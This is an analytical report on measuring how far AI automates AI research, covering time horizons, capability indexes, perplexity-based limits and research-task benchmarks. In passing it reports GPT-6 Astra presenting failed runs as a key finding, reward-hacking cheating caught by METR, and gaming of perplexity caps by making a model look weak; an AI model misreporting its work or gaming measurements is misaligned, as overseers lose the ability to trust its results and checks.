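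Naam is right that benchmark horizons do not carry over at face value, but several differences between the two measures inflate his ratios. One is the choice of 80%. Impossible tasks, which Naam lists among the objections he has received, could also matter a great deal. METR removes broken tasks, while a busy researcher may ask an agent for something that can't be done or leave out a fact it needs.

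The invented model from the previous section has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, it would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. That would cut its 80% horizon to about ten minutes, but its 50% horizon only to about 2 hours 40 minutes. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, it would have no meaningful 80% horizon, however good it was.

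Comparing horizons at 50% success is less sensitive to this problem. GPT-6 Astra's test horizon of about 40 hours is about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's October rates. That ratio is about half of Naam's, though it is rough and the researchers' agents may have included weaker models.

The longest projection, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, also looks too long. GPT-5's 50% horizon was more than five times its 80% horizon, and Claude Opus 4.5's was nearly 11 times. At those ratios, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of roughly four to seven hours. Naam's ratio of 33 is more believable than his ratio of 133 because it converts an internal horizon of 12 minutes to a test horizon of 6.6 hours, which is within that range.

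The time estimates may not match either. METR's hours are closer to what a new hire would need, while OpenAI's classifier may have estimated the time for a researcher who already knew the code. If newcomers take three times as long, 40 METR hours are about 13 employee hours, and the ratio at 50% falls from 18 to 6. Nobody has published the timings needed to check that factor of three.

The rules for success also differ. METR's models work alone on tasks that come with everything they need. OpenAI's researchers can step in whenever they like, and if they correct an agent early to save time, a success that might have been unaided counts as assisted. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If that was still true in October, the unaided rate of 35% would imply an overall success rate above 70%. Agents that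 need an occasional correction can speed up research a lot, although they are some way from replacing researchers.

Other differences make the gap look smaller than it is. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and they presumably keep the ones they expect an agent to do badly. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents produced at OpenAI in the first eight months of 2026. A horizon for all research, including the work people keep for themselves, would be shorter than the horizon for delegated tasks.

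Naam also lists the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he studied. His main ratios compare each company's internal results with projections for its own models, so such a lead could not explain them. The lead would also have to be very large, since a 33-fold difference in horizons corresponds to a year and a half at METR's November rate.

Part of the gap is likely to be real even after these corrections. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models averaged 65% when staff graded them on Epoch's own work. For forecasting, it matters more whether the gap is growing, and the answer depends on the reliability chosen. At 50% reliability, OpenAI's rates imply that the internal horizon grew 2.6-fold from March to October, compared with 3.8-fold for a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months. At 80%, they imply that it grew by only about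 a third. Two dates from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, can't establish a trend, but they favour a slower forecast than METR's chart alone would give.

### How long would be long enough?

Forecasters have named very different time horizons, partly because they have different milestones in mind. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It doesn't regard this as full automation. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but has described that goal without specifying a task length.

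METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* considers a higher bar, the point at which agents match human researchers on challenging projects that last for months. This is a natural threshold for research because a project of that length can run from an idea to a finished result. *AI 2027* goes further. In Naam's description of the scenario, AI can complete tasks by 2027 that would take people years. But its forecasters extrapolated time horizons to estimate when AI would become a "superhuman coder", and Epoch AI notes that they placed the automation of AI R&D after that, so even the best-known forecast built on horizons needs something besides a horizon to get from coding to research.

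The date depends much less on which of these lengths is chosen than on whether any length is enough. Three working months are about 500 hours and three years are about 6,000, a 12-fold difference that steady growth at METR's November rate would cover in 13 months.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. A working year is 250 times as long as an eight-hour task. To extrapolate to year-long projects, a forecaster has to assume that long work is difficult for the same reasons as short work, just to a greater degree.

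The case for this assumption is that people already do long projects in short pieces. A laboratory divides a year's work among several people, who split their shares into weeks and days and leave notes so that others can take over. An AI that reliably completes week-long tasks could do a year's work by completing 50 of them. Companies can also reorganise research to suit AI. Coey, in *On Jaggedness*, expects them to build new sequences of tasks in which AI is strong at every step, instead of copying the sequences that people use.

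But a chain depends heavily on its weakest steps. Suppose a project needs an agent to write serving code and then monitor a training run, and the agent succeeds at each step independently at OpenAI's average rates. It would then finish the project unaided about 20% of the time. Perfect monitoring would raise this only to 25%, while perfect serving code would raise it to 79%. Getting better at tasks that AI already does well therefore does little to increase the length of the projects it can finish.

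In a real research project, someone also has to work out what the tasks are. For example, they might have to decide in week 20 what to do in week 21, after a result that nobody expected. They may have to admit that the original question was a bad one, or drop a method after four months of work on it. METR's short tasks have a fixed goal and a scoring program, so they barely test these decisions.

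Human time is a good measure of difficulty when a task mainly requires time, which may not be true of tasks that depend on judgement. A senior researcher may choose the next experiment in ten minutes, but if that choice draws on ten years of experience, a newcomer might not choose well even with a month to think about it. Classing such decisions as short tasks would then understate their difficulty.

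AI shows signs of starting to contribute ideas. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement, and they credited people with the ideas the company sampled from the work behind GPT-6 Astra. But for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Agents may therefore acquire research judgement that time horizons don't reveal.

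Fully automating AI R&D may also not require AI to do every task that human researchers do. Epoch AI divided AI R&D into more than sixty tasks and said it was unclear which of them AI would have to do. For example, AI systems might not need to write memos for one another, and future AI might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all. A year-long time horizon could then be more than enough for some parts of the work and irrelevant to others.

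The claim that some time horizon is sufficient has the least support of the three premises. Nobody has tested it, because no model has done a year of open-ended research unaided. A horizon of several months would still make large parts of research much cheaper, which could noticeably speed up AI development.

### Which reliability matters

METR's headline time horizon uses a 50% success rate, and Naam's comparison uses 80%. Which rate matters depends on how much work it takes to find a failure.

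Suppose a task takes a researcher four hours, the agent costs almost nothing to run, and each attempt has an independent chance of success. If she can check an attempt in ten minutes, a 50% success rate means she spends an average of 20 minutes checking per success. Even if only one attempt in ten works, she spends an average of 100 minutes, less than half the time she would need to do the task herself. For this kind of work, even a 50% horizon is stricter than necessary. Speeding up training code is an example, because a program can measure the speed and confirm that the output hasn't changed.

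If a task takes a researcher four hours and checking each of the agent's attempts takes three, then at a 50% success rate she spends an average of six hours checking per success, which is longer than doing the task herself. The agent saves her time only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time, so the 80% horizon is a better guide than the 50% horizon.

In practice, repeated attempts help less than this, because models fail some tasks every time. GPT-5 did so on about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon. If a model likewise failed every attempt at a third of the 50 week-long tasks in a year's project, people would have to step in for about 17 of them, however many copies the laboratory ran.

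Neither percentage is adequate when failures go unnoticed. If a project builds on 20 results, and each has an independent 5% chance of containing a hidden error, the chance that all 20 are sound is only 36%. The project's reliability depends on how many accepted results are wrong, which a time horizon doesn't measure. A model that fails half the time but reports every failure could be more useful than one that fails a tenth of the time and hides its failures.

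Failure also does more harm in some AI R&D tasks than in others. OpenAI's agents had a high success rate at monitoring training runs, but a missed fault could waste days on thousands of chips. An agent that succeeds 25% of the time at writing serving code may do less harm if tests catch the bad code before anyone uses it.

### What would count as strong evidence

A convincing time horizon would be measured on real research projects, picked at random from a company's records before anyone knew whether AI could do them. The sample would include work that researchers now do themselves instead of giving it to AI, and experts would grade any work that a program can't. To show a trend, the company would give the same projects to each new model. Employees who know the code would provide the human completion times for at least part of the sample.

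The projects would also have to last long enough for later steps to depend on earlier findings. A 50% horizon of three months on such projects would be strong evidence that full automation was near, if two other conditions held. First, the horizon would have to be about as long for choosing and designing experiments as for coding, since the average can be high even when AI can't do one of the steps. Second, where checking is slow or unreliable, the AI results that the company accepts would have to contain no more undetected errors than its own researchers' results.

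A one-year horizon on METR's current kind of task would be weaker evidence than that. It would show that AI could do very long, well-specified technical tasks, which would be a good reason to expect faster research. But if the unaided success rate on tasks such as serving code had stayed near 25%, we could infer little from the horizon about when human researchers would become unnecessary.

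## Capability indexes and perplexity

A time horizon comes from a single collection of tasks, which METR has had to extend as models improved. A capability index depends less on any one test. The best known is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, it used 37 benchmarks in spring 2026.

### One scale for models and tests

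The ECI has a circular logic. A model counts as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. Epoch AI handles the circularity by estimating everything at once, with a statistical model similar to those that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

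score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

Here is an invented example with two models, P and Q, and three benchmarks. Only the scores come from testing.

| Benchmark | P's score | Q's score | Fitted difficulty | Fitted slope |
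|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73% | 95% | 120 | 0.1 |
| Middle | 12% | 88% | 140 | 0.2 |
| Hard | 5% | 27% | 160 | 0.1 |

The last two columns come from setting P's ability to 130 and Q's to 150, then rearranging the formula as ln(score / (1 − score)) = a(C − D). On the middle benchmark, the left side is about −2 for P and +2 for Q. It rises by 4 over 20 points of ability, so the slope a is 0.2. It crosses zero halfway between the models, so the difficulty D is 140.

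The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding ten to every ability and difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, and doubling them all while halving the slopes leaves a(C − D) unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes two values by hand, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. With many models and benchmarks, no set of values reproduces every score exactly, so Epoch AI looks for the best overall fit.

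Suppose a newer model takes only the hard test and scores 73%. The formula gives it an index score of 170. An old model that took only the easy test and scored 27% gets 110. The two models have no test in common, but the index still places them on the same scale, 60 points apart. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a general score.

### What a point means

Points on a capability index are equal steps in the sense that each one multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. With a slope of 0.1, ten points multiply the odds by 2.7, whether the model starts at 100 or 140. But a score of 150 means nothing on its own, and a model at 150 isn't 15% better at research than one at 130.

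When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a small error in the index becomes a large error in any time horizon converted from it. Epoch AI's table gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Three points either way would change the converted time horizon by a factor of about 1.5, and the horizons that Naam projected from ECI scores have the same kind of uncertainty. Claude Fable 5's interval also overlaps almost entirely with that of GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 161.7, so we can't tell from the index which model is better.

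Progress looks steady, with the best scores rising in roughly straight lines, partly because of how Epoch AI chose to write the formula. The formula could instead use a new unit, U = 2^(C/5), which doubles every five points. It would predict exactly the same benchmark scores, but the straight lines would become exponential curves, and the data can't show which chart is right. A sudden kink in the line would still be there after a smooth relabelling of the axis, but a gentle upward curve might not.

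Even a kink in an index's trend may come from a change in the mix of tests. If models' maths ability rises by 10 points a year and their coding ability by 20, an index that weights the two equally rises by 15. Once the best models score nearly 100% on the maths tests, those tests no longer distinguish between them. If all the new, harder tests are in coding, the index starts to rise by 20 points a year, although neither skill is improving faster than before.

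Epoch AI also refits the whole index when it adds results, so a model's score can shift without anyone retesting it. Gemini 3 Pro has 153.1 points in the table above but 154.0 in another Epoch AI analysis. The trend also depends on the analyst's choices. One of these analyses uses separate straight lines for reasoning models (14 points a year) and other models (six points a year), while the other uses a single line that bends in April 2024.

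### Outliving the tests

Epoch AI estimates that most benchmarks are useful for only one to three years before they saturate. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam published in 2020, is typical. Understanding AI reports MMLU scores of 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4, and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't honestly score much above 93%.

An index can continue as tests get harder because some models have taken both old and new ones. For example, models that did moderately well on MMLU also attempted harder tests, and their results link the two. But people have to keep writing harder tests. Claude Fable 5's interval is 6.4 points wide, compared with 2.3 for GPT-5.1. Some of the difference arises because GPT-5.1 scores close to GPT-5, which Epoch AI uses to fix the scale, but a shortage of tests that still challenge the newest models probably contributes.

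Combining so many tests into one score hides differences between skills. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that performs like a 160 on maths but only a 155 overall. If its maths improves further, its general score rises, whether or not it has become better at designing experiments. Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, of which the software index is more relevant to AI R&D. A specialised model can also get a low general score and still be excellent at its speciality, which might be what a laboratory needs.

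An index that averages benchmarks can't measure a skill that the benchmarks leave out. Epoch AI needs results between 0 and 1, so it excludes tests such as WebDev Arena that rate models against one another. Most of the remaining tasks are verifiable, and the score hardly reflects good judgement about which experiments should get computing power. Developers can also train for popular benchmarks. Epoch AI tries to limit cherry-picking by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, but that doesn't help if a model has become better at the tests than at the work they represent.

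### Private versions

Other organisations have adapted the method. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with the ECI. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version has more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, while progress at the top of the ECI comes more from maths. For that reason, he would watch Anthropic's version more closely for signs of a feedback loop. However, outsiders can't inspect or rerun the internal benchmarks.

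Scaling can also cause differences. Todd had heard that Anthropic mistakenly set the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 instead of the original June version. Epoch AI gives the October version 134.3. If Anthropic kept GPT-5 at 150, the mistake would have widened the gap between the two models from 15.7 points to 20, making every lead over GPT-5 look 27% too large. Anthropic gave the original version 130 in figures it published in December.

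METR also has an index, the MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues modelled for their November update on capabilities relevant to AI R&D. Scores on these scales are not interchangeable.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text outside its training data, so it requires no benchmark questions. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it gave the four tokens that actually come next in a line of code probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Their product is 1/16, and their geometric mean is the fourth root of that, or 1/2. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean, which here is 2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

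Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. In this example it is ln 2, or 0.693. A lower loss means better prediction.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the measure as a shared yardstick on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a vast amount of data. For instance, working out what an unfamiliar program is for helps to predict its next line.

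He also published OpenAI's own results for 13 models, measured on internal code that the company had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the last of these models. Over a passage of 100 tokens, that increase makes the correct text about ten billion times as probable.

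Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is developing a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

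Perplexity has some support as a metric outside OpenAI. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called it a natural metric to track and to build limits around. A METR colleague, speaking personally, said it was a much better basis for limits than training compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A limit on compute would miss those gains, but a limit on perplexity would capture them because they lower the loss.

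### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

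First, loss measures only the pretrained model, before reinforcement learning. The table shows his examples, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports them, with ECI scores added for comparison.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), or "3.6" | Nearly the same | 133 | 134.3 |
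| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 | 141.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on Anthropic's index, which is over a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. Ranking the models by loss would put GPT-4.5 well ahead of o3, but both indexes put o3 ahead. The public scores are within two points of Anthropic's own for all seven models, so the objection doesn't depend on Anthropic's private benchmarks. A limit on loss set in 2024 could have allowed all the progress from GPT-4o to o3.

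The blind spot mattered most before 2026. thezvi notes that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the ECI rose by 27 points. Since then, loss has fallen about seven times as fast as before, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026).

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a limit would miss. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released from January 2025 to July 2026, and predicted each one's ECI score from its release date and the perplexity of its pretrained version. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% as fast as the best such models improved overall. If this also holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit would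 at most halve the speed of progress. His data also come from a period without a limit. A limit would give companies a reason to put more money and staff into everything it didn't cover.

Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the number by changing how they set up training or format the evaluation. The choice of tokens affects it too. If another model gave the invented line of code the same overall probability of 1/16 but divided it into five tokens instead of four, its loss would be 0.555 instead of 0.693, although it predicted the line no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would appear closer to a naive limit. Measuring loss per character would fix this, and Ivanov made a similar adjustment.

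Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. Secret questions are a decent defence on ordinary benchmarks, where developers want their models to look good, but a developer under a cap wants its model to look weak, which is easy however secret the text is. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most alternatives, short of sabotage of that kind. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast the losses fall but not how low they are. Kaplan's suggestions include evaluators working inside the companies, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

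The third objection is that if a cap covers only pretraining, developers will expand reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". The warning is worth taking seriously partly because reinforcement learning can also reward the kind of cheating that METR caught in GPT-5.6 Sol.

These objections are decisive against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki's proposal also mentions "other measurements". Kaplan, too, wants several measures, covering overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests, but they have yet to settle which other measurements would count and who would check them.

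### From a score to a cycle

Pachocki recommends perplexity partly because it works "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process". That is an advantage in a safety limit, which should apply to a dangerous model whoever built it, but it is a serious weakness when trying to detect a self-improvement cycle. A loss of 0.70 or an ECI score of 170 would look the same whether AI or people had found the improvements.

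The first step in interpreting a gain is to separate out the effect of training compute. If a company trains a model with ten times as much compute as the last one and its loss falls from 0.80 to 0.76, the extra compute may explain the whole gain. The same fall with no extra compute would be software progress. Companies could show which it was by publishing the training compute and data behind each point on their loss curves. Epoch AI has done something similar with capability scores, using training compute figures to estimate how much of the improvement came from better software.

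Even then, someone would have to show that AI was responsible for the software progress. The best evidence would be a record of who proposed and tested the important changes, ideally with an estimate of how long people would have needed without AI. For a self-improvement cycle, the resulting model would also have to speed up the next round of discoveries enough to outweigh their growing difficulty.

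An index could give earlier warning if its scores predicted how useful a model is in research. To test that, a company could score several successive models, give each to researchers working on comparable projects, and see whether the higher-scoring ones saved more time. The projects would have to include choosing experiments as well as coding them. If a ten-point gain reliably brought a large improvement in finished research, the next ten-point gain would be evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. Without such a test, a record score doesn't show that research is moving faster, because a shortage of chips may still be delaying experiments.

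## Tests built from AI research work

Tests of research work grade a model on pieces of AI R&D. They are more direct than a capability index because the tasks resemble work that AI companies pay people to do.

Most of these tasks involve programming, but unlike general coding tests, they also require the model to find out what works by experiment. In a coding test, the model might have to fix a function that sorts dates wrongly. Someone already knows how the function should behave, and the model can often find the fault by reading the code. In a research task, it might have to make a training run 20% faster without making the resulting model worse, and nobody may know whether that is possible. The model has to guess at a change, use some of its limited compute to test it, and work out whether a small gain is real or due to chance, so even a model that programs very well could waste all its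 compute on poor guesses.

### An inventory of the work

Economists usually study automation by breaking jobs into tasks, often with O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US occupations. The entry closest to an AI researcher at a leading company lists only 15 tasks. One of them, analysing problems and developing solutions that involve hardware and software, covers almost everything an AI engineer does.

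Epoch AI therefore drew up its own inventory of more than sixty tasks in June 2026, divided into six categories. One category, "Run", has three parts: watching training and evaluation runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service stable for users. Epoch AI split a task in two if AI would plausibly automate the halves at very different times. It also went into more detail on decisions that need "taste", such as whether to scale up a new training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will make them well.

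Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of it. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request and a person supervises. At 5, AI works with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective. Averaging them would mislead, because a task rated 5 and a task rated 1 have the same average as two tasks rated 3. In the first case a person still has to do one of the tasks almost unaided, while in the second a person has to direct both.

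An inventory like this shows which parts of the job a better test score applies to. Most tests of AI research work so far cover designing experiments and writing the code for them.

### RE-Bench and the effect of time

METR's RE-Bench, released in November 2024, is the best-known early example. It has seven tasks. One is to speed up a kernel, a low-level program that runs on a graphics chip. Another is to use small experiments to predict the best settings for a much larger training run. A third is to repair a language model whose word representations have been scrambled.

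The tasks have different units, such as seconds or loss, so METR converts every result to a common scale:

score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

Every participant starts with the same working but mediocre solution, which scores 0. A strong reference solution prepared by the task's designer scores 1. Suppose the starting solution has a loss of 2.0 and the reference solution has a loss of 1.5. An attempt that reaches 1.6 scores 0.8, and one that reaches 1.4 beats the reference and scores 1.2.

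METR had 61 experts make 71 attempts of eight hours each. They scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference in 24%, so the tasks were hard but not hopeless. The comparison with AI depended on the time allowed:

| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
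| 32 hours, over several attempts | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people, which helped most when time was short. People gained more from extra hours. Taken alone, the two-hour result would suggest that AI had overtaken human experts at AI research, but the 32-hour result suggested that it had not.

An agent can split 32 hours into 64 half-hour attempts and have only the best one count. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of finding a strong solution, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. This strategy works because a program can identify the best attempt, so it helps much less on tasks that require judgement, where checking is slow.

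Even in 2024, agents built on OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote better kernels than all nine experts who tried that task. A superhuman result on one piece of AI R&D is therefore weak evidence that a self-improvement cycle is close. RE-Bench's tasks are also smaller than real projects, with clearer goals and quicker feedback. METR later included these tasks in the set it used to measure time horizons.

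### The tests of late 2026

METR's recent evaluations of Anthropic's models have used Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Human contestants in the public competition had cut the time from 45 minutes to under three by early 2025. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its strong result on this test and information from Anthropic. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI R&D.

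A speed competition is harder to saturate than an exam because a model can keep beating the record. But the competition's winning code is public, so a model may have seen many of the best tricks during training. A fast time could therefore reflect skill at combining known methods, which is useful in research but different from discovering new ones.

Ordinary collections of tasks are becoming too easy to measure the limits of the most capable models. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of them centred on R&D. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not set an upper bound on its abilities, which it said would require more hard tasks. By November, Kinniment and colleagues were describing capabilities relevant to AI R&D as "getting harder to measure" in the title of METR's update.

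When an outside evaluator's own tests can't provide a limit, it depends more on the developer. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR's own tests were supplementary. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

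One of those supplementary tests, Sunlight, covers more of the research process than a speedrun does. The agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report, so it has to decide what matters as well as make something work.

PaperBench, a replication test OpenAI released in April 2025, asks a model to read a machine-learning paper and reproduce its results with code written from scratch. It covers 20 papers, and its rubrics break the work into 8,316 items, which another model grades. The best agent averaged 21% at launch, but that score is a poor guide to models released since. The rubrics give partial credit for a long project, but the model doesn't have to make the hardest choice, because each paper supplies the research question and a method already shown to work.

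Commercial evaluators have also started to test this work. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, alignment and "recursive self-improvement". *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. The overall ranking, like a capability index, hides such differences, and the scores for single domains may be noisy. If the tasks are evenly spread, each domain has about 19, and a model that passed half of them would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 28% to 72%.

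### Tasks without an answer key

Unlike a speedrun, some tasks in METR's November update can't be graded by a program, because the grader has to judge whether a research idea is worth pursuing. In one, models designed new AI evaluations that METR might use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs.

News reports of the results seem to conflict. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar". Faisal also reports both findings, but the summary above his article says no model cleared the bar.

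Both findings can be true if work can clear the bar by being competent but must meet a stricter standard to be useful. A proposal can be good enough to discuss without being worth weeks of a researcher's time. On that reading, the best model has improved markedly in a year but doesn't yet produce evaluations that METR would adopt. It is too strong to say either that no model cleared the bar or that AI can now do this part of METR's job.

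In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR has also used a dataset of this type in its pre-release evaluations. METR (2026) identifies it in the evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 as Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a set of conceptual arguments with ratings. Judging arguments matters in research because researchers often have to decide whether the argument for an experiment holds up before they can run it.

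A test of how well a model grades arguments needs a standard of correctness, and a common choice is the average rating from several experts. The model's score is how closely its ratings match that average. Comparing each expert's ratings with the average of the others gives a human baseline. However, a model loses marks if it notices a flaw that all the experts missed. This matters little while models are clearly worse than people, but it could hide the point at which they become better.

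Judgement also matters for tasks that have automatic tests. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), staff checked by hand whether real software projects could accept code an agent had written for them without substantial extra work. They looked for five kinds of failure, including missing core functions and inadequate testing, and compared their verdicts with the automatic scores. Checking by hand takes a lot of work, but it can catch problems that lead maintainers to reject code that passes its tests.

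METR still has too few judgement tasks to plot a trend line like the one for time horizons. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI took its tests from its staff's regular work, which includes planning research projects, running pilot experiments and designing graphics. Staff grade a model's output against the rubric they would use for a colleague's. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

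Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared October's top average of 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this score doesn't mean the job is 65% automated, because models may be passing the easier items. The models could generate promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could carry out.

One failure shows why a person still had to check everything. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was studying could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. This conclusion was wrong, but the code had run, and a program might have accepted the output.

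Epoch AI tested six models for a second report in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of them met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

The two leading models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the 17-point gap between them suggests that the index may not reliably predict how useful a model will be in research. Five categories of work at one organisation are too few to show how often such gaps occur. Epoch AI also doesn't train frontier models, and some of its tasks, such as graphic design, have little to do with AI R&D.

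In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. METR had seen similar problems in June with Claude Mythos 5, which chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information on an open-ended research task. The weakness is more believable because two organisations found it with different tasks.

A strict pass mark also means that automation could arrive suddenly. If a task has ten rubric items and a model independently passes each with 82% probability, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. Raising the probability for each item to 93% would raise the chance of meeting all ten to 48%. Real progress may be slower, because the last items a model learns to pass are likely to be the hardest. But AI has already automated one task, basic chart-making, which Epoch AI dropped from the test after Fable 5.1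 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try.

The table sets these tests against the four stages of research that Chan and colleagues describe.

| Stage | Tests that cover part of it | What they mostly leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | METR's evaluation design, Epoch AI's project planning | Deciding which of many teams gets scarce compute |
| Designing the experiment | RE-Bench, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun | Very large codebases that many people share |
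| Running it | Small training runs in the same tests | Faults across thousands of chips |
| Analysing the result | Sunlight, Epoch AI's pilot experiments | Whether a gain holds in a much larger model |

### Whether the gap is growing

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Reinforcement learning is the likely cause, because it suits tasks that a program can score. Choosing a research direction may produce one ambiguous result after several months, which gives a training process very little to learn from.

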